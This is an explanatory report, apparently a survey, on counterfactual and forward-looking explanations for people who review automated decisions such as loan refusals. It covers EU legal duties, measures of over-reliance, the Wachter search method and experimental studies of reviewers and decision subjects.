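# Counterfactual and Forward-Looking Explanations in Human Review of Automated Decisions

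## What does a reviewer of automated decisions do, and how is the reviewer's work measured?

In human review of automated decisions, a computer system recommends or decides, and a person accepts, changes or rejects the result before it affects someone. Lenders, courts and hospitals use versions of this arrangement. So do people who supervise AI agents, which are systems, usually built on a language model, that use tools, files or websites to carry out a task in many steps. These supervisors approve or block the agent's next action.

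In one example, a woman asks a bank for a three-year loan of $12,000. The bank's model uses her income, her credit score, the size of the loan and a few other figures, and recommends a refusal. An employee, the reviewer, then opens the file and has to confirm the refusal or overturn it. The applicant is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. She wants the loan or, failing that, some idea of how to get one next time, while the reviewer needs to know whether this refusal is a mistake.

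The bank could show the reviewer an explanation along with the word "refuse". A counterfactual explanation states how the inputs would have had to differ for the model to give another output. For example, the model would have recommended approval if the applicant's monthly income had been $4,100 instead of $3,400. A forward-looking explanation shows what the system predicts will happen under each available action, such as an expected loss of $900 if the bank lends and no gain or loss if it refuses.

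The counterfactual and the predicted loss are both "what ifs", but they give different kinds of information. The counterfactual is a statement about the model, and it can be true even when the model is wrong about the applicant, who may be starting a better-paid job next month. The predicted loss is a claim about the world, so it can be false. Neither display directly shows whether the reviewer should overturn the refusal.

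*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the overseer's work into monitoring what a system does and intervening when something is wrong, which requires both the understanding to recognize a problem and the power to act on it. The paper also describes three levels of what might be expected of an overseer. At minimum, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. A harder task is to spot and override individual errors. The hardest is synergy, where the person and the system together do better than either would alone. A loan reviewer must at least spot and override individual errors, and banks that advertise "human plus AI" lending implicitly promise synergy.

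### The legal duty

In Europe, the reviewer's role comes partly from law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and affect a person legally or in a similarly serious way. When the regulation allows such decisions because they are necessary for a contract with the person or because the person has consented, Article 22(3) gives that person the right to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. It does not specify what the reviewer should examine or how well the reviewer must perform.

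Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems, which include most credit scoring of individuals, to build them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the system's output. This bias is the central weakness of human review, and resisting it is much harder than being aware of it.

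These oversight duties do not apply yet. The 2026 Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The National Law Review reported the law's entry into force in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Having a person in the process does not guarantee review. Routine approval "supplies no oversight at all", according to *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026). That study followed eight university tutors who reviewed a learning assistant's conversations with students over three months. The tutors disliked the repetition and never became sure that their corrections had any effect. In a shorter study, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), computer scientists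 and psychologists had 20 minutes to check the grades an AI system had given to 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating.

The 2025 paper relays a useful list of what an overseer needs to be effective: the power to intervene; enough knowledge to recognize a problem; self-control, which a tired reviewer lacks; and the motivation to do the job properly. A what-if display can supply some of the knowledge, but it does not help a reviewer who has 15 seconds per file or whose manager disapproves of overrides.

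### What an agreement rate hides

The most obvious statistic to collect on a reviewer, how often he or she goes along with the system, is close to useless on its own for a simple arithmetic reason.

Over-reliance is following the system when it is wrong, measured as the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer accepts. Under-reliance is rejecting the system when it is right. Discrimination, which here does not refer to unfair treatment, is how much more often the reviewer follows right recommendations than wrong ones. Suppose three reviewers each get the same 90 loan files, and the system is right on 60 and wrong on 30. Each reviewer follows it on exactly 60 files, so all three have an agreement rate of 66.7%.

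| Reviewer | Right recommendations followed (of 60) | Wrong recommendations followed (of 30) | Over-reliance | Discrimination | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catches every error | 60 | 0 | 0% | +100 points | 100% |
| Picks files to overturn at random | 40 | 20 | 66.7% | 0 points | 55.6% |
| Overturns only good recommendations | 30 | 30 | 100% | −50 points | 33.3% |

In general, for a task with two options, let *a* be the share of cases in which the system is right, *r* the share in which the reviewer follows it, and *x* the share in which both happen. The reviewer is correct when following a right recommendation, which happens in a share *x* of cases, or when rejecting a wrong one, which happens in a share 1 − *a* − *r* + *x*. Accuracy is therefore 1 − *a* − *r* + 2*x*. Since *x* cannot be larger than *a* or *r*, or smaller than zero or *a* + *r* − 1, accuracy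 must lie between |*a* + *r* − 1| and 1 − |*a* − *r*|.

When *a* and *r* are both 66.7%, accuracy can range from 33.3% to 100%, as shown in the table. If the reviewer follows the system 90% of the time, the range shrinks to between 56.7% and 76.7%. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) uses the same reasoning but gives 43.3% to 77.7% for the 90% case. That looks like an error, since a reviewer who overturns 10% of recommendations can change accuracy by at most ten points in either direction.

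So a reviewer who nearly always agrees can do little damage or good, while one who agrees less often might be excellent or terrible. The reviewer in the middle row, who overturns files at random, gets 55.6% right, but the bank would have got 66.7% right without any review.

Discrimination is a much better measure, but it isn't sufficient either when the system is already good. Suppose the system is right on 95 files out of 100, and a reviewer catches three of the five errors but wrongly overturns four of the 95 correct recommendations. Discrimination is high, at about 56 points, yet only 94 decisions end up correct, one fewer than with no reviewer. As systems get more accurate, the reviewer's false alarms matter more because there are more correct recommendations to overturn.

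A reviewer can agree with the system without relying on it. If the reviewer would have refused the loan anyway, confirming the refusal isn't evidence that the system influenced the decision. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore uses a narrower definition of over-reliance, which covers only cases in which a person starts with the correct answer, sees wrong advice and switches. This excludes cases in which the person's first answer already matches the advice.

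To apply this measure, researchers have to ask people for an answer before showing them the recommendation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance by people's behaviour, and 20 of them used this procedure. The loan reviewer usually receives a file with "refuse" already on it, and nobody asks what the reviewer would have decided alone. Twenty of the 22 experiments also used novices. Both differences are reasons to be cautious about applying the experiments' results to a bank. Asking for an answer first probably makes reviewers perform better than they would at work, because having to commit to an answer makes people think about the case.

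### Why not just ask the reviewers?

It is easier to ask reviewers whether they trust the system and like its explanations, and researchers have often done so. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) saw some value in such questions, because preference and trust may predict whether people will pay attention to a system and follow it in realistic work. But they objected that an interface should produce the right amount of trust. A reviewer who trusts the system too much misses its errors, and one who trusts it too little rejects good recommendations.

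A trust questionnaire can't show whether a reviewer relies on a system too much, too little or appropriately. Raees and Papangelis distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. One reviewer may trust a system because it tends to agree with him, without ever having checked it, and another may distrust it but follow it because she has no choice. A more basic problem is that a trust score usually covers the whole system, while the reviewer has to judge each file separately. An explanation that makes every recommendation feel 10% more convincing will score well on a satisfaction survey, even though it also makes the wrong refusals more convincing.

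### The dispute over "appropriate reliance"

Most researchers who measure behaviour say that reliance is appropriate when people follow the system if it is right and reject it if it is wrong. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, has argued on a statistics blog that this definition is incoherent. Her example is a person who correctly judges that the system is more likely to be right than they are, and accepts a recommendation that turns out to be wrong. Most people in the field would record this as over-reliance, although the person made the best decision available. A reply in the same discussion compared this to an even-money bet that a fair die will land on 1, 2, 3 or 4, which is a good decision even if the die lands on 5.

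Hullman and three colleagues formalize this in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu et al., 2024). They point out a contradiction in how researchers read their own results. In many experiments, people with AI help do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. That suggests under-reliance, since they would have scored higher by always following the AI. Yet when the same researchers count errors case by case, they find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong recommendations, and they diagnose over-reliance, which calls for the opposite remedy.

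Their alternative defines the reliance level as the probability that the person goes with the system when the person's own answer differs from the system's. It then calculates the score an ideally rational reviewer would have achieved with the same information. The appropriate reliance level is the one that ideal reviewer would show, and a person can fall short of the ideal score for two separate reasons.

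In an invented example, a reviewer and a system disagree on 100 loan files, and each correct decision earns one point. Sixty of the applicants have ordinary salaries, and the system is right in 80% of their cases. The other 40 have irregular incomes, and the system is right in only 30% of their cases, while the reviewer is right in 70%. In practice, the reviewer follows the system on 80 of the 100 files, regardless of income type.

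| Who decides | Expected correct decisions out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| The system, always (the better of the two alone) | 60 |
| An ideal reviewer, who follows the system on the 60 ordinary files only | 76 |
| An ideal reviewer who has to follow the system on 80 files | 68 |
| The actual reviewer | 56 |

Good review could add at most 16 correct decisions to what the system achieves alone, and Guo and colleagues use this gap as their unit. The actual reviewer loses eight correct decisions (76 minus 68) by following the system too often, which they call reliance loss and which here equals half a unit. The reviewer loses another 12 (68 minus 56) by following the system on the wrong files, a discrimination loss of three quarters of a unit. Discrimination loss is related to discrimination as defined above, but is measured in payoff.

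The separation helps the bank choose a remedy. If the reviewer misjudges the system's accuracy, the bank can show the reviewer the system's track record. If the reviewer knows the track record and still follows the system on the wrong files, the bank may need better incentives, a better display, or a procedure that makes people think before they accept. Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three well-regarded experiments and in each found specific sources of loss that the original interpretations had not taken into account.

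The example also supports Hullman's complaint. The ideal reviewer follows the system on every ordinary file and so accepts 12 of its 40 wrong recommendations. By the usual measure that is 30% over-reliance, even though no reviewer could have done better with the information in the files.

This critique is convincing against over-reliance figures taken on their own, but less so against comparisons. If an experimenter randomly assigns people to two screens, shows both groups the same files, and finds that one group accepts more of the wrong recommendations, then the screens made a difference, whatever the ideal figure would have been. The experimenter also has to look at the right recommendations, because a screen that makes people reject more recommendations, right or wrong, will also reduce over-reliance.

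The alternative also has drawbacks, because it requires the reviewer's unaided answer, a payoff for each result, and the correct answer for every case. The last is a problem outside the laboratory where, as Jakubik and colleagues mention, we see only the outcome of the option someone chose. If the bank turns the applicant away, nobody learns whether she would have repaid. The bank's records therefore can't show that a reviewer wrongly confirmed a refusal, whichever definition of reliance is used.

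### Explanations that raise compliance

Guo and colleagues note in a footnote that some explanations are computed from the case and the recommendation, both of which the ideal reviewer already has. Such an explanation gives that reviewer no new information, so it cannot change the decision. Real reviewers don't know the model completely and overlook things in the file, so an explanation may well help them use the information they have. But an explanation can be accurate without helping them. Whether it helps is a question about human psychology that only experiments can settle.

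One of the more realistic experiments took place at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 people screen 48 early-stage innovations, producing 3,002 decisions. According to a summary by the Harvard Business School AI Institute, the entries came from the 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge, and the screeners were 72 experts and 156 non-experts from the community. The language model GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each entry. One group of screeners worked without AI, a second saw only the recommendation, and a third also saw a written rationale.

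Screeners with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations than those without, especially when it recommended rejection. Adding rationales increased compliance further but did not improve the quality of decisions compared with the recommendation alone. Lane and colleagues attribute the effect to how persuasive the rationales were and how consistent they were across the judging criteria, which suggests that screeners treated coherence as a sign of correctness. They also report some evidence that the rationales led people to reject unconventional entries with high potential, though they present this as a concern rather than a firm result.

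In the 2025 version both groups with AI did better than the group without. The 2026 version is harsher on the rationales, at least as the trade journalist Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes it: bare recommendations improved decisions and narrative explanations did not. Screeners who saw rationales wrongly rejected more entries, and they less often made what the researchers call productive overrides, in which a person correctly goes against a flawed recommendation. (Wright describes all 228 as experienced evaluators, which doesn't fit the Institute's count of 156 non-experts.)

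The formula for accuracy shows how bad this is. If people follow a system more often and their accuracy stays the same, *x* has grown by exactly half as much as *r*, so half of the extra acceptances were of wrong recommendations.

The study's result has two limitations. "Wrong" meant that an independent expert panel disagreed, and experts can misjudge a young project too. A language model's rationale also differs from a counterfactual explanation of a loan model. The language model's fluent reasons may have little to do with how it arrived at its recommendation, whereas anyone with access to the loan model can test the counterfactual by changing the applicant's income to $4,100 and seeing whether the output changes.

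*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a large experiment in which explanations of varying persuasiveness did not meaningfully change people's accuracy compared with showing the prediction alone. The paper notes that this matches the typical result for explanations based on feature importance, which rank the inputs by their weight in the model's output. Exploratory analyses also gave tentative signs that the more persuasive narratives made people worse at telling the system's right predictions from its wrong ones.

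## What is a counterfactual explanation, and whom was it made for?

Counterfactual explanations of automated decisions came out of a legal argument. Before the GDPR took effect in May 2018, lawyers and computer scientists disagreed about whether it gave people a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, thought it contained no such binding right. The word "explanation" appears only in Recital 71, part of the regulation's non-binding preamble. They also doubted that seeing inside the model would help most people. A modern model can have millions of parameters, its owner wants to keep them secret, and a rejected applicant could do little with them.

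They proposed telling people what would have changed the result. In their example, a lender refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 and tells him that he would have been offered the loan if he had earned £45,000. The lender can say this without explaining how the model works internally. They wanted organisations to provide such statements after both favourable and unfavourable decisions, even where a person had taken part in the decision.

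Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactual explanations to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what they could change to get a better decision later. Steps toward a better later decision are now called recourse. One counterfactual may not serve all three purposes. "You would have got the loan if you had been ten years younger" explains the refusal and may give the applicant a good reason to contest it, but the applicant can't act on it.

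Wachter and colleagues' formal definition also requires all other inputs to stay the same. A counterfactual explanation describes only the model, not causes in the world. They compare this to a person who trusts somebody because she is a Capricorn. He would have trusted her less if she had been born in June, which explains his belief but is not evidence about her honesty.

### Searching for the nearest approval

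There are usually countless ways to turn a refusal into an approval, so the method looks for the smallest change that does it. Let *x* be the applicant's data, *x′* an altered copy, *f* the model, *y′* the score we want, and *d* a measure of distance. The computer looks for the *x′* that minimises

λ × (*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

The squared term penalises an altered file that misses the target score, and the distance term penalises large changes. The number λ sets how much the target matters compared with the distance. The search goes like this:

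1. Start from random values for *x′* and leave the model itself alone.
2. Adjust *x′* in small steps that lower the total, with the same kind of optimiser that trains neural networks.
3. Raise λ and repeat until the score is close enough to the target.
4. Start again from other random values, because a search can get stuck, and keep the best answer.

A hypothetical lender approves a loan if 2 × (yearly income in tens of thousands of dollars) − 3 × (number of late payments) is at least 5. An applicant with an income of $40,000 and two late payments scores 8 − 6 = 2, so the lender refuses her.

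Suppose that only her income may change and that $10,000 counts as one unit of distance. With λ at 1, the total is lowest at an income of $53,750, which scores 4.75, so the lender would still refuse. With λ at 10, the answer moves to $54,875, which scores 4.975. The method keeps raising λ because the answer approaches the true threshold of $55,000 as λ grows. Since the final answer can still fall short of the threshold, a programmer should always run it through the model before displaying it.

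If we also allow late payments to change, having one fewer is a second way to bring the score to exactly 5. To tell which of the two changes is nearer, we have to compare dollars with late payments. Wachter and colleagues do this by dividing each change by the typical spread of that input among the applicants and adding up the results. We set the spread of late payments to 1 and try two spreads for income.

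| Change to the file | New score | Distance if incomes spread by $10,000 | Distance if incomes spread by $20,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income rises to $55,000 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| One late payment fewer | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The nearest counterfactual is about her late payments with the narrower spread and about her income with the wider one. The applicant, the model and the refusal are the same in both cases, so when a reviewer reads "she would have been approved with one late payment fewer", that explanation partly reflects a programmer's choice of units.

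Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring the spread with the median absolute deviation, which for income is the median of the applicants' distances from the median income. For five applicants who earn $30,000, $35,000, $40,000, $50,000 and $120,000, the median income is $40,000 and the median distance from it is $10,000. The standard deviation, a more familiar measure, would be about $33,000, mostly because of the one rich applicant, and using it would make income the nearer change. The median absolute deviation resists such outliers, but if most applicants have no late payments, it is zero for that feature. The formula then divides by zero, and someone has to pick a number by hand.

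Another advantage of adding up absolute changes is that the answer tends to alter only a few inputs. If we had squared the changes instead, with an income spread of $10,000, the nearest approval for our applicant would be an income of about $44,600 and 1.3 late payments, which is impossible because late payments come in whole numbers.

Wachter and colleagues ran into the same problem with real data. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. One black student had a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. With squared, unscaled distances, the search proposed a race of −0.3, though the variable can only be 0 or 1. When they restricted race to those two values, the search changed the student's race to white and raised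 the grade average to 5.3. For another student it proposed a grade average of 8.4. With absolute distances scaled by the median deviation, the search left the first student's grade average at 3.3, but changed the student's race to white and raised the exam score to 33.5.

That last answer is damning for the model because it shows that the prediction for this student depended on race. But as they point out, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes one way to get a different result and there may be others.

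The method treats the inputs as independent, although a higher income may lead to fewer late payments. Wachter and colleagues defend this partly by noting that one use of the method, checking the file for mistakes, needs no causal model. If errors in the recorded values are independent and follow a Laplace distribution (a bell-like curve with a sharp peak), the probability of any set of errors falls exponentially with the scaled distance *d*. The nearest counterfactual therefore gives the most likely set of recording errors that would have caused the lender to refuse the applicant's loan.

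This is probably the most useful reading of a counterfactual for a reviewer, but it needs different scaling. The formula uses the typical difference between applicants as the spread, but it should use the typical size of a recording error. A bank that has seen her payslips will rarely get her income wrong by $15,000, however much its customers' incomes vary. It might quite easily have put someone else's late payment on her file.

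### What later methods add

By 2025, researchers had proposed more than 350 algorithms for generating counterfactuals, according to *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025). Most keep the basic idea but add terms to the quantity that the computer minimises, or limit which counterfactuals it can consider.

A common addition is to look for varied answers. DiCE (short for "diverse counterfactual explanations"), which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan published in 2020, searches for several answers at once and rewards them for differing from each other. For two answers at distance *d* from each other, the reward is 1 − 1/(1 + *d*)², which is zero when the answers are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart. At an income spread of $10,000, our applicant's two routes are 2.5 units apart and the reward is 0.92, so DiCE would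 tend to show both. This partly eases the scaling problem, because the reader no longer depends on a single "nearest" answer. DiCE then restores changed inputs to their original values wherever the new result still holds, which keeps the number of changes small.

Upadhyay and colleagues mention the objection that an outsider shown enough counterfactuals could game the model or even reconstruct it. This is a serious concern for a bank that writes to applicants, but it hardly applies to the bank's own reviewer, who could see fifty counterfactuals or type new values into the file and see how the score changes.

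Other methods are designed to make the altered file plausible. The smallest change that flips a model's output can be meaningless to a person. This is most obvious with images, where imperceptible changes to a few pixels can change which object a classifier identifies. Some methods therefore keep the counterfactual close to real examples in the training data, and others pull it towards a prototype, a typical member of the target class. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) asked people to produce their own counterfactuals for misclassified images of handwritten digits and doodles, and compared the results with those of several algorithms. People made larger, meaningful edits rather than minimal ones, bringing the image closer to a typical example of the other class.

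This matters for review because these people were explaining errors. Somebody who sees a 7 that the computer took for a 1 wants to know what a proper 7 or 1 looks like, and has little interest in where the classifier's boundary between them lies. This is less clear for loan files, since few people have a mental picture of a typical creditworthy applicant.

Many methods also limit what may change. A programmer can mark race as fixed, or allow the number of years someone has owned a home to rise but never fall. This makes sense for recourse, since there is no point in advising an applicant to become younger, but it can harm a review. If the law students' race had been fixed, the search would have returned only a higher exam score, and a reviewer would have missed the most important fact about the prediction, that it depended on race. Similarly, our applicant can't undo her past late payments,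 so a recourse tool should leave them out, but the reviewer may want to check those entries.

Finally, some methods return ranges, such as "an income between $55,000 and $70,000 and at most two late payments", instead of a single value such as "an income of $55,000". VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, note that only some of these methods guarantee approval for every combination inside the ranges. Without that guarantee, an applicant could do everything the explanation suggests and be refused again.

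### Quality scores and what people think

With hundreds of algorithms to choose from, researchers need some way to compare them, and they mostly use formulas. Delaney and colleagues cite a survey in which only 36 of 127 papers on counterfactuals reported any test with users, and just 7% tested rival methods against each other. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, examined whether the formulas are a reasonable substitute. They took seven of the standard ones:

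| Metric | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
| Sparsity | The number of inputs that change |
| Proximity | The total size of the changes |
| Closeness | The average distance from the altered case to its five nearest neighbours in the training data |
| Diversity | How independent the changed inputs are of one another |
| Oracle score | The probability of the new result according to the model, times its probability according to a second, separately trained model |
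| Trust score | How much nearer the altered case lies to training cases with the new result than to those with any other result |
| Completeness | How much of the weight of the model's five most important inputs belongs to inputs that change |

Liedeker and colleagues then had 167 people from an online panel rate 85 counterfactuals about poisonous mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. The participants judged whether each explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying, and whether the prediction seemed accurate. The researchers averaged the answers into one score per explanation.

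Only the trust score had a statistically significant correlation with people's ratings over the whole set. The correlation was 0.307, which accounts for about 9% of the variation in ratings. The other six metrics all had correlations smaller than 0.1. Combining metrics didn't help. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 possible combinations in five kinds of predictive model, and on average even the best kind did worse than always guessing the mean rating.

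The pattern also differed between topics. For mushrooms, several metrics had moderate to strong negative correlations with the ratings, which Liedeker and colleagues take to mean that people preferred fewer and smaller changes. For obesity the correlations were mostly positive, and for heart disease there was no clear relation. The direction of these correlations is somewhat uncertain, because the paper describes a scale on which 1 is the most favourable answer and 4 the least, and doesn't mention reversing it before calculating them. The overall relation is weak whether or not the scale was reversed.

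With only 25 to 30 explanations per subject, the study could reliably detect only large correlations, and it used a single algorithm. But a metric that stands in for human judgment ought to show a large correlation, so the failure to find one is informative. The bigger limitation for this report is that people judged whether an explanation satisfied them. Those judgments, like answers to trust questionnaires, are a poor guide to whether the explanation would help them notice a wrong prediction.

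### What actually changed since last time

A counterfactual describes hypothetical changes to a system's inputs. When the system has judged the same person before, a reviewer might also want to know which inputs have actually changed since then. The two kinds of changes are easy to confuse on a screen because both appear as lists of inputs with an old and a new value.

Suppose our applicant also applied last year, when she earned $45,000 and had one late payment. Her score was 9 − 3 = 6, and she got that loan. This year her score is 2. Her income fell by $5,000, which lowered her score by one point, and she made another late payment, which lowered it by three. Undoing the late payment alone would be enough for an approval. Restoring her old income alone would raise her score to 3, which is still a refusal. So the fall in income is a real change, but it doesn't explain the refusal by itself.

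The computation is simple if the bank kept last year's file. For a model that just adds up its inputs, multiply each change by that input's weight. If inputs interact, for instance because low income counts only against people with late payments, the result depends on the order in which we make the changes, and the usual remedy is to average over all orders. The bank also has to check whether it changed the model in the meantime. Let *g* be last year's model and *f* this year's. Then

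*f*(new file) − *g*(old file) = [*f*(new file) − *f*(old file)] + [*f*(old file) − *g*(old file)]

The first bracket is the effect of the new data, and the second is the effect of the new model. If last year's model subtracted only 2 points per late payment, she scored 7 last year and has since lost 5 points, 4 because of her data and 1 because of the bank's revision. A bank that stores the files but not the old model can't separate the two effects.

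A record like this could plausibly help a reviewer find mistakes. An income that drops from $45,000 to $4,500 in a year looks like a typing error, and a reviewer can see that without a counterfactual. But the earlier decision may have been wrong, and a first-time applicant has no record.

Published experiments that give such records to reviewers seem to be very rare. *From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025) studies a loosely related case, smart homes in which software controls devices by fixed rules. Its system distinguishes a device's previous state, its current state and the state the user expected. If a lamp was off, is now on, and should have stayed off, the software looks for the smallest change that would have kept it off, and discards anything outside the user's control, such as the weather. In a test with 17 people, users liked these counterfactuals when they wanted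 to fix a problem, but preferred a plain statement of the cause when short of time. The study is tiny and about preferences, but the finding on time pressure may be relevant to reviewers, since many of them are short of time.

### Counterfactuals from language models

Everything so far assumes a search that queries the model repeatedly. With a language model, it is tempting to skip the search and ask the model directly. A bank that uses one to assess applications could ask what would have to be different for the model to approve an application, and would get a fluent answer within seconds.

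Mayne and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested such answers by feeding the altered inputs back to the models that had proposed them. When asked only for a counterfactual, the models usually gave a valid one, meaning that it did change the prediction, but they altered the input far more than necessary. When asked for the smallest sufficient change, they usually altered the input too little to change the prediction. This trade-off appeared across several models and datasets.

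Suppose a language model decided by the same rule as our two-input lender. Asked for any counterfactual, it might propose an income of $90,000 and no late payments. That scores 18, so it is valid, but it is useless for understanding a refusal at a score of 2. Asked for a minimal counterfactual, it might propose an income of $42,000, but that scores 2.4, and she would still be refused. A reviewer who believes the second answer will wrongly think this was a close case.

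The remedy is to treat the model's statement as a guess and test it. Software can run the altered file through the model, several times if the output varies between runs. If the guess works, the software can search for a smaller change that also works. Tested and untested counterfactuals can have the same wording on screen, so the reviewer needs to be told which kind they are reading.

### The law has the applicant in mind

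European law has moved towards the 2017 proposal. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Wachter and colleagues read this narrowly, as a right to a general overview of the system. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice read it more broadly in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The customer in that case wanted to know why a mobile phone operator had refused them a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check.

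The Court held that such a person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complicated formula isn't enough. The Court added that it could be sufficient to tell the person to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. That is very close to a counterfactual explanation, but the Court did not require it. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

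Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people affected by certain decisions that rest on the output of a high-risk system. The organisation that used the system must explain clearly what role the system played in the procedure and what the main elements of the decision were. The article doesn't mention counterfactuals. It covers decisions that a person made with the system's help, so a human reviewer's approval doesn't remove the duty to explain.

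Both rights belong to the decision subject. The reviewer has to rely on Article 14 of the same Act, which does not specify the kind of explanation. A bank could therefore write a counterfactual for its letters to applicants, show the same text to its staff, and assume that it serves both groups. Neither the case law nor the original proposal supports that assumption.

### What decision subjects do with them

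Even for applicants, the evidence is mixed. VanNostrand and colleagues asked 252 people to imagine they had been refused a loan. Half saw counterfactuals with a single value for each input, and half saw ranges. Everyone then answered twelve questions about the model's behavior, such as which change would most likely lead to approval or whether the model would accept a given new application.

People who saw ranges got an average of 9.24 of the twelve questions right, against 5.46 for those who saw single values. They were also more confident, choosing "very likely" over "somewhat likely" an average of 2.17 times on the four prediction questions, compared with 1.31 times in the other group. The extra confidence was mostly deserved, as more confident people tended to score higher. Many who saw single values had assumed that an application close to the suggested one would succeed, which is often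 false with this kind of model.

So the format matters a great deal for understanding a model. But all twelve questions were about what the model would do, not about whether a refusal was a mistake.

Upadhyay and colleagues studied whether a counterfactual leads to good plans. Their participants played career counsellors who helped rejected internship applicants choose courses before applying again. The applicants were short of money, so speed mattered, but the model that rejected them had no data on their finances or on when the courses took place. Participants saw either a counterfactual, which gave one set of skill levels that would have led to acceptance, or "reason codes", a ranked list of the three skills that counted most.

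Applications succeeded at about the same rate with counterfactuals (78.5%) as with reason codes (77.2%). But when the counterfactual's courses took three semesters and a two-semester plan existed, successful plans averaged 2.90 semesters with counterfactuals and 2.47 with reason codes. Since every successful plan took either two or three semesters, roughly nine in ten people with a counterfactual took the slower route, most of them by simply following its suggestion, compared with about half of the people with reason codes. Nevertheless, 74% of participants said they preferred the counterfactuals, mainly because they were so specific.

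In another experiment, participants who saw two counterfactuals succeeded more often than those who saw reason codes, at 88.1% against 72.3%. But when both suggestions were slow, their plans took 2.95 semesters, against 2.36 with reason codes. The participants were paid volunteers planning for imaginary students, and real applicants know their own lives better. Still, a precise suggestion seems to make people stop looking for facts the model lacks.

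That should worry anyone who wants to give counterfactuals to reviewers, because much of what a reviewer can contribute is knowledge of facts the model lacks. The loan officer may know about the applicant's new job, or that her late payment dates from a week when the bank's website was down. Upadhyay and colleagues note that an applicant's situation differs from that of someone who makes decisions for a living, so their result doesn't carry over directly, but it does show how the harm could arise.

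### What a reviewer needs instead

A reviewer can't learn from a counterfactual whether the refusal was right. If 100 people each earn $40,000 and have two late payments, and 30 of them would repay the loan, the two-input lender still refuses them all. All 100 get the same counterfactual, because the computer derives it from the model and the file alone. The sentence "one late payment fewer would have meant approval" is equally true of the 30 the lender should have accepted and the 70 it was right to refuse.

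To separate the two groups, the reviewer needs information that differs between them. It might be a document that contradicts the file, a fact that the model never received, or a better estimate of what would happen if the bank lent the money. The counterfactual can at best point to where such information may be found. If a single late payment decided the case, it is worth taking two minutes to check whether that payment was really late. If race decided it, the reviewer has found a fault, whether or not the applicant would repay.

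The original proposal did leave some room for this. Wachter and colleagues described several ways an organisation might handle a contested decision, from having a person decide afresh and ignore the algorithm to having an algorithm decide again with nobody involved. They thought the reasons for the original decision would be useful in every version except the fresh start, since they could reveal wrong data or a bad inference. But in these cases the decision subject has already complained and pointed to a possible problem. A loan officer with a stack of files usually has no complaint to go on, and would have to notice from the counterfactual alone that an entry should be checked.

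## Do counterfactual explanations help people catch a model's errors?

To test whether counterfactuals help reviewers notice errors, researchers need cases they know the system gets wrong. Some participants must see the recommendation without an explanation, or researchers could mistake a benefit of the recommendation for a benefit of the counterfactual. As in any study of over-reliance, researchers must also examine how participants respond to correct recommendations. Few experiments with counterfactuals meet all these conditions. Most have used laypeople recruited online, and professionals such as therapists and judges may behave differently.

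### Guessing who will reoffend

Many US courts use risk scores when deciding whom to release before trial. In the most direct test, *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023) trained a model on real defendants' records to predict reoffending from age, past convictions, juvenile charges and the current charge. They then asked 559 online participants to rate 30 defendants each, from 0 to 10, on how likely they were to commit another crime before trial. Participants also saw each defendant's race and gender, which the model didn't use.

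One group saw only the defendant's profile, and a second also saw the model's score. Two groups saw the score with three counterfactuals from DiCE, each describing a change to the profile, such as a different age, that would have switched the defendant's classification between lower and high risk. The last two saw the score with feature attributions, calculated with a standard method called SHAP, that list how much each input raised or lowered the output.

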